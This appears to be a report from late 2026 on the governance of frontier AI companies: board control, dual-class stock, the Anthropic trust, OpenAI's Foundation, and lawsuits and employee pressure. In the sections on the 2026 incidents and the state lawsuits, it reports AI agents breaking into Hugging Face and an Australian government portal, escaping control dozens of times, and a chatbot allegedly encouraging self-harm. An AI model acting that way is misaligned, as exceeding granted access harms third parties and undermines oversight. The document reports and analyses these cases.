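| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, or the Foundation by changing the board |
| Alphabet (Google) | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through their votes | The board, if Page and Brin accept it |
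| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through his votes | The board, though he could then replace the directors |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Musk, through his votes | The board, though he could then replace the directors |

These are legal powers, but a board that uses them may be unable to make its decision last, as OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 showed.

### How Anthropic divides its votes

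Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. Anthropic's registration statement gives each class different rights:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | One per share; together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
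| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects the other four, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus.

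If every public shareholder opposed one of the founders' candidates for the board, the founders would still win by at least 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic could not weaken their majority by selling more stock, because new Class A shares would only divide the same 49.9% among more people. The real margin would be wider, since the founders own Class A shares too. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million each, or roughly a tenth of the company by his figures. Even if the public won all three seats, the trust's four directors would still outnumber the new ones.

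A majority of the seven founders decides how to use the Class F share, so any four can control it, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If the other five turned against the Amodeis, they could vote both siblings off the board. But they would control only three seats, so they would need at least one of the trust's directors to vote with them to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive.

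While the founders' Class F share exists, other shareholders could decide a contested election only if the founders deadlocked. If one founder had left and the other six split three against three, the Class F votes would generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A candidate whom 60% of Class A votes opposed would then lose.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. It has no fixed end date, so it could last for decades. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that when it ends, Class A shareholders would elect the three directors, but the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Shareholders would probably need more than one annual meeting to replace all three. They still would not control the board, because the trust's share has no expiry date at all.

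### How the trust could replace Amodei

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over strategy and daily management. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect to vote for his removal. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with others who would. The board has seven members, so four votes are a majority and the founders' three directors could not prevent the dismissal.

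This is a stronger check than exists at Meta or SpaceX, where the chief executive chooses the people who would judge him. But the trust's majority is fragile. Zinner reports that one of its four seats requires additional approval, so the trust apparently cannot fill a majority of the board on its own. A single vacancy also weakens that majority. In early October, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counted only three directors whom the trust had elected: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been vacant since May.

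With six directors, those three could block a decision but not pass one on their own. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as Amodei would have had in a vote on his own job. But he would not have needed to break a tie to keep it, since a tied vote to dismiss someone normally fails. The trustees had the power to fill the vacant seat but had left it open for about five months, which does not suggest that they were preparing for a confrontation.

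### Who chooses the trustees, and who can overrule them

Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance, but the committee cannot veto their choices. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require all its members to be independent directors, but it exempts "controlled companies," and Anthropic is one because of the trust's power over its board.

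Anthropic's trust had four of its five trustees when the company filed its prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke and Stubbs joined only in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees are accomplished, and their lack of a financial stake is an advantage. But Stokel-Walker reports that the founders helped select the first trustees, and because trustees choose their own successors, neither shareholders nor the public vote on who serves.

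It is less clear who could override the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the trust's own lawyers, said that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" and said the required majority would grow over time. In October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which the company had not published.

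The listing then changed who holds the votes. Outside investors together have less than half of the general vote, so if the founders' share counts toward a supermajority, outside investors cannot reach one without the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust jointly, which would give employees an important role. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' special stock as a source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

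On this reading, the override mainly protects the current leaders. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei against the founders' wishes, the founders would need to win over the employees, who might well support him. Their savings and jobs depend on the company, as those of OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to resign unless Altman returned. Anthropic's employees could use a vote instead of having to make that threat. But they might side with the trust, and the founders would then have difficulty overruling it.

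Large business partners may have influence without votes. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all of it nonvoting. Suppliers that own such shares also have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressured Anthropic. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but it helped reverse the board's decision.

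### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Investors can't vote Altman out of OpenAI, because the Foundation, a charity without shareholders, chooses all of the company's directors. If a majority of the Foundation's board wanted a new chief executive and the company's board refused, the Foundation could replace the company's directors.

In practice, nearly the same people would be on both sides of that disagreement, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Stokel-Walker names two who do not: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to remove Altman, they would need four of the other nine for a majority of the Foundation's board. As company directors, those nine could already try to dismiss him, so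 the Foundation adds little protection against a chief executive who has their support.

Directors who sit on both boards do know the business well, and the Foundation might be even weaker if its directors saw only what the company chose to show them. More directors like Christiano, who can observe the company's board without sharing responsibility for its decisions, would keep much of that knowledge while making the Foundation more independent.

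OpenAI had not completed a stock market listing by early December 2026. Under the present rules, a listing would not give the public a say, because people who bought shares could not elect anyone. Investors may therefore want to pay less for the shares, or may ask OpenAI to change its structure first. In June an expert told Fortune (2026) that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants." The expert said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement if the structure prevented a listing at a reasonable valuation.

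Fortune also described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, although a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end its trust and OpenAI's investors have no comparable power over the Foundation. But most of the Foundation's directors also run the business they oversee, whereas Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board. For removing a chief executive, that separation probably matters more than a permanent legal right, since a right is of little use if its holders approved the conduct in question.

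### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The founders' shares at Alphabet and Meta, like Musk's at SpaceX, carry ten votes each. A founder with such shares can outvote everyone else by owning about 9.1% of the voting stock, which is how Page and Brin can control Alphabet while owning so little of it.

Pichai is in a weaker position than the other four chief executives because he does not control his company's votes or belong to the group that does. Together, Page and Brin could elect directors who would dismiss him. This makes him answerable, but only to two people whom neither the public nor other shareholders can remove.

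Zuckerberg and Musk are both chief executives and controlling shareholders. Their boards can question them, and their directors have the same legal duties as other directors. But a director who voted to dismiss either man would need that man's votes to be re-elected. Musk's majority at SpaceX is so large that he would win easily even if every other shareholder voted against him.

xAI is now only one part of SpaceX, which makes it harder still for investors to object to how Musk runs it. Someone who dislikes the design of Grok, xAI's chatbot, cannot sell shares in xAI without also giving up a stake in rockets and satellites. SpaceX's prospectus presented Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as ways to give users "greater flexibility and control," according to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*. An investor who considered those modes reckless could do little except sell.

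Anthropic's founders have less control over their board than Zuckerberg or Musk have over theirs, but their voting power depends less on keeping their stock. A founder with ordinary super-voting shares loses votes by selling or donating them. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the Class F share. But that share ceases to exist when enough of them leave, and it carries no vote on the trust's four seats.

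### Should founders be safe from their shareholders?

The main argument for insulating AI companies' leaders is that safety can be expensive. Withholding a dangerous model reduces revenue immediately, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster never appears in the accounts. Investors focused mainly on the next few quarters may want to replace directors who withhold a model. Anthropic's founders told prospective investors that they had withheld their most capable model until safeguards were ready, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were intended to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

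The law can push directors toward profit even when shareholders do not. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* (July 2026), a Delaware court held that directors of ordinary corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization." Directors of public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, must also weigh other people's interests.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, refusing his offer could have breached their duties because it was so much higher than what the company seemed to be worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered who the buyer was.

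Legal permission to put safety first would not help directors much if shareholders could vote them out for doing so. That is a good reason to protect Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, but a weaker reason to protect its founders. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $21 billion. Even after giving away 80% of them, a founder would still hold more than $4 billion in shares. The founders' special share protects them from other investors' interest in profit, but it does not remove their own financial interest in it.

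It doesn't protect them from competitors either. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company in that position has a strong incentive to hurry, whoever owns its shares. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly.

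Insulation also protects leaders regardless of how they use their power. An investor who thinks Anthropic is too reckless has as little power as one who thinks it is too cautious. If the founders of any of these companies became careless or misjudged a serious risk, outside shareholders could not correct them. Gadinis, who is broadly sympathetic to Anthropic's structure, worries most about whether outsiders would find out about such problems. He points to corporate scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before anyone else. Anthropic itself warns that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

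Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, but companies keep adopting them. According to data from finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Past returns seem to support the practice. Since 1980, technology companies with multi-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

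These figures do not show that unequal votes made the companies perform better. The most promising companies may be more likely to have multi-class shares because their founders can insist on keeping control when investors badly want to buy in. Three years may also be too short to reveal the danger of permanent control, which is that a founder who was right at first may later be wrong, possibly decades after listing. Shareholder returns are a poor measure of harm to people who own no shares, since a company could reward its investors well for three years while putting other people at risk.

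The strongest case for insulation therefore supports Anthropic's trust more than founders' voting control. The case for the trust would be stronger if someone else chose some of the trustees and if the trustees had to explain their decisions publicly. If the founders' voting control expired on a fixed date unless the other shareholders renewed it, the company would keep the early protection and those shareholders could reconsider it later.

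### What a stock market listing adds

Listing on a stock exchange gives outsiders more information about a company, even when it gives them no control. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic's registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. Once listed, a company must publish quarterly and annual reports, promptly disclose certain major events and report the results of shareholder votes. Its executives must also report their trades in its shares.

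*SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million on November 27, a week after the offering closed. He had bought them that day by exercising stock options at about $1.30 each. Executives often sell some shares after a listing, and Rao kept about two million more, along with options on millions of others. Before the listing, the public would probably not have known about such a sale. If executives sold heavily shortly before bad news about a model, Form 4 filings would help journalists and regulators notice.

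Shareholder votes can also be informative when the founders are certain to win, but the published totals may understate dissent. If 80% of Anthropic's Class A votes opposed the founders, the overall result would show only about 40% opposed, and a reader would have to separate out the founders' votes to see how isolated they were. Many Americans will own the stock only through retirement funds, whose managers usually cast the votes.

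A stock market listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. People who bought shares can seek damages if the company misled them about something important, such as a hidden safety failure. Broad warnings make these cases harder to win. A company that warned investors about "existential risks to humanity" can argue that they knew the risks, although it cannot use a general warning to excuse a specific false statement.

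Delaware law also makes it much easier for investors in a listed public benefit corporation to challenge how directors balance profit and the public interest. While the company is private, the people suing must together own at least 2% of its shares, but once it lists, $2 million worth is enough. At Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion, which only a few of the world's largest investors could own. A pension fund or a group of wealthy individuals could easily own $2 million worth.

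Investors who meet the threshold can sue, but they would still have to show that the directors had failed in their duty to balance these interests, and judges usually defer to directors on such decisions. A successful suit might bring damages or force a change in practice, but judges very rarely remove a chief executive. Someone who owns no shares could not bring either kind of case, even if an AI model had harmed them.

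## Can courts and attorneys general hold AI companies to account?

Courts can make an AI company pay for harm, hand over records and change how it works. State attorneys general have the broadest power to ask courts to do this. At least ten states had sued OpenAI by late November 2026, and dozens of private suits were pending. Few of the cases have been resolved, and no chief executive has lost their job because of one.

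### Who may sue

American courts generally hear a lawsuit only from someone with standing, which means a personal stake in the dispute or a specific legal right to bring it. Someone harmed by a chatbot can sue over that harm, but believing that OpenAI has betrayed its mission usually isn't enough to give a person standing.

| Who sues | Over what | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Deceiving consumers, endangering the public, misusing a charity's assets | No injury of their own |
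| Donor to a charity | Breaking the terms of a gift | Usually, specific conditions attached to the gift |
| Shareholder of a public benefit corporation | How directors balance profit and the public interest | 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
| User or bereaved family | Injury or death | Proof that the product helped cause it |
| Advocacy group, under California's business law | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices | Money or resources of its own that it lost |

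The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so in principle everyone alive is a beneficiary. If everyone could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers and receive contradictory orders from different judges. The law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general, who acts for the public. A charity's directors can usually sue too, as can some donors, though Musk sued too late. California's attorney general may also let an outsider sue on the public's behalf, but is free to refuse.

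This arrangement depends heavily on one official, the attorney general, who has many other duties and a limited staff. If the attorney general decides not to act, citizens can do little except elect someone else.

Public benefit corporations are even harder for outsiders to challenge. Under Delaware law, their directors owe no duty to people simply because those people have an interest in the company's stated public purpose. Without that rule, almost anyone affected by AI could sue the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI. Shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can sue, but at OpenAI that stake would be worth about $17 billion, and investors that large have little reason to sue directors for putting profit ahead of the public purpose.

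### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure in October 2025. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had authority because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California had authority because it operated and held assets there. Jennings had been reviewing the plans for more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

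Campaigners, including Not For Private Gain, had pressed both attorneys general to intervene, and the consumer group Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after what Jennings's office called "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Jennings then formally stated that she did not object to the revised deal, and Bonta signed an agreement with the company.

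Under the agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.

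The Foundation can appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of stock. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one Foundation director besides the committee's chair did not also sit on the company's board. It must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The Foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own power over the board or a move out of California. He can hire experts to review such a transaction at OpenAI's expense.

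### How well the promises can be enforced

Either side can take a dispute over the California agreement to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's consent. Bonta made his approval conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him and reserved all his other legal rights. If the company concealed something important, he could argue that he is no longer bound to accept the restructuring.

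But the agreement sets no fine for breaking it, so Bonta would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He also can't veto a transaction when he receives notice of it, though three weeks is enough time to ask a court to block it if his lawyers already have a good case. The Foundation's board, which overlaps almost entirely with the company's, may also give up its special stock, and with it control of the company.

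Critics immediately raised some of these problems. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

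Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreements in September, nearly a year after they took effect, and found some evidence that the safety committee does its job. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Musk's trial that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had held up other releases and that it had met no resistance. Weissman's criticism is therefore too strong if he meant that the nonprofit never restrains the company. But Kolter did not give the public enough detail to judge whether the delays were long or the risks serious.

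The campaign also found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors. OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. OpenAI had not yet named its second Foundation-only director when the campaign wrote its review, but Paul Christiano's appointment that month appears to have met the requirement.

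Another complaint is that OpenAI may be freer to disregard the stricter promises in its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, because a California AI safety law exposes it to penalties for violating a newer, narrower document. The older policy commits OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches a critical level of danger. The newer document, which OpenAI published in May 2026, omits this commitment.

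### The 2026 incidents and what OpenAI disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on July 21 and later published a technical report. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but had advised that stopping it "was not required." Nobody outside the company knows whether the Foundation's safety committee heard about that decision at the time.

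Fifteen state attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). They also told the company to preserve its records of the incident, including those about how it discovered the attack (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). Such a demand places little burden on a company at first, but courts can punish the company if it destroys evidence after receiving one.

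OpenAI then disclosed more incidents. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The public therefore learned of many of them months after they happened.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not find out until September, according to the Australian publication Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable." If OpenAI also took three months to notice the breach, its monitoring was poor. If it knew in June, it left the government unaware for three months.

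### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30. On November 16 he sued the company and the Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring while assuring the public that its tests were under strict control.

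Bonta brought the case partly under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove the deception claim, he must show that OpenAI's assurances about safety were likely to mislead people, but he doesn't have to show that any customer relied on them. His other claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that covers conduct, such as blocking a road or polluting a river, that interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta says OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet and leave other people to pay for protection.

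The deception claim looks easier to prove, because Bonta can compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what its staff knew. Public nuisance law has been useful but slow in California, where local governments sued former makers of lead paint in 2000 and obtained a $305 million settlement in 2019. Lead paint was in people's homes, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face mainly affected one company, so OpenAI may argue that the danger to everyone else is speculative.

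OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, about a third at most. Some of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot check. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of the incidents it knows about. He described its response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

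He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers unlawful and remove the danger to the public. He is also seeking the return of any money or property it obtained improperly, the profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. California courts have sometimes allowed high counts. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted each marketing communication as a separate violation.

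OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, citing its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

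Pusateri is right that other companies have the same problem. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic and Meta models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious. But pointing to other companies is a weak answer to the charge that OpenAI deceived the public about its own testing.

Bonta did not bring a separate claim for breaking the 2025 agreement. To prove that directors had weighed profits in a safety decision, he would need evidence of what they discussed, which he may not have. He could still raise the agreement later if documents from this case supported a claim. He is also seeking penalties from the Foundation, a charity whose assets he is supposed to protect. He may have had little choice but to sue it, since the Foundation controls the company and its committee oversees safety.

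### Advocacy groups try to sue for the public

Two private lawsuits test whether citizens' groups can do what attorneys general do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

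Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This should help people suing over an agent's actions, because a company cannot escape blame just by showing that no employee told the agent to attack. Plaintiffs must still prove that the company's AI caused the harm. The group's more immediate problem is that OpenAI will probably challenge its right to sue, because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers and not the group's.

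The other suit is much more ambitious. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits say the companies cannot prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they also claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat.

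The groups probably make that claim to establish standing. California's Supreme Court held in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, that diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice can count as a loss, so the groups may well be allowed to sue. Winning the order they want would be far harder, because one state judge would have to halt much of a national industry that neither Congress nor the state legislature has chosen to halt.

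### Harm to chatbot users

Families have also taken AI companies to court. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son during long conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. Value The Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that Bonta and Jennings wrote to the company the next month about this death and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, saying that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work."

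Proving what caused a suicide is difficult because the person may have had many reasons. Companies can also argue that a chatbot's words are constitutionally protected speech, not a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not persuaded by that argument and allowed most of a mother's case against Character.AI to continue. She had sued the company, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's death.

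That case never reached a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle it along with suits by families in other states. They did not disclose the terms. A settlement spares grieving parents a trial and may pay them well, but it gives other families no ruling they can use, and the public sees few of the company's records. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided a family's case against OpenAI.

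The suits may have changed the products anyway. Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls after the California parents sued. Bonta said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's actions and by a conversation with Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The companies faced news coverage and pressure from officials at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the courts contributed.

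In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state attorney general's office also named Altman as a defendant, alleging that he and the company had ignored safety warnings and put children at risk. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws.

The eight states say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and seem compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that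 the models share human values. A judge may find that request too remote from harm to ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It also said that states should adopt policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and Bonta is a Democrat, so OpenAI cannot easily dismiss the state suits as the work of one party. But the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young people.

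### Why lawsuits rarely replace a leader

Chief executives tend to keep their jobs even after very expensive cases. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, and Mark Zuckerberg still runs the company. Suing an executive by name, as Florida did with Altman, makes the case more personal, but if executives acted in good faith, Delaware law lets companies cover their legal costs and often what they owe.

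Lawsuits are better at uncovering information. Once a case is under way, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. The public learned that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed two models only because Kolter testified in Musk's case. If Bonta's suit survives OpenAI's early objections, he could question Altman about the 80 incidents, and a judge could penalize the company if it withheld records.

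Charity law gives attorneys general their best chance of removing a leader. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit, in 2020 over its leaders' spending. Wayne LaPierre, who had led it for three decades, resigned just before the trial in January 2024. A jury found him liable for misspending the group's money, and a judge later barred him from holding a paid position with the group for ten years.

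An attorney general could try something similar with Altman, a director of the OpenAI Foundation. But LaPierre spent a charity's money on private flights and other luxuries, which jurors can easily see was wrong. Colleagues have accused Altman mainly of misleading them, and it would be harder to prove that this violated his duties to the charity. Losing his seat on the Foundation's board also would not automatically end his job at the company.

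Federal regulators can also seek to bar executives of listed companies from leadership positions. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Elon Musk of misleading Tesla's investors with a tweet about taking the company private, and asked a court to ban him from running any public company. Musk settled within days. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he gave up the chairmanship for three years but remained chief executive.

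## Can employees and customers put pressure on AI company leaders?

Employees can put pressure on an AI company by speaking out or resigning, and customers can take their money elsewhere. Neither group needs a court's permission or a seat on the board. Both tried in 2026. OpenAI amended a military contract after one backlash, and Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators soon after a researcher publicly resigned. No AI company's chief executive lost power because of either group.

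### What gives employees leverage

The most capable models depend on a fairly small number of researchers whom competitors are eager to hire, so a company that lost many of them at once could not quickly replace them. OpenAI's staff used this power in 2023, when their threat to resign helped return Altman to his job as chief executive. But no AI company's staff appear to have made a threat on that scale to remove a chief executive.

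Employees also learn about dangerous behavior in models long before outsiders do. Benton (2026) warned in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing." He had left two weeks earlier and was about to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems.

### Two open letters

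Early in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter asked the companies to turn down business, but OpenAI still made a deal with the Pentagon.

A second letter, "Pacing the Frontier," appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development across the industry. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI,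 191 of Google and 62 of Meta, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* by the pseudonymous akrolsmir (2026).

This letter did little to challenge company leaders. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI supported the letter in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time, so an executive could sign without changing anything at work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause."

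Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may value their privacy, but others may have worried about their careers, even though senior executives had signed the same text.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training, partly in response to employees' concerns. The Hugging Face break-in was a good reason to do so even without the letter, so the letter's effect is hard to measure. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws did borrow its wording in a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), which urged the companies to work together to "pace the frontier."

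### Resignations

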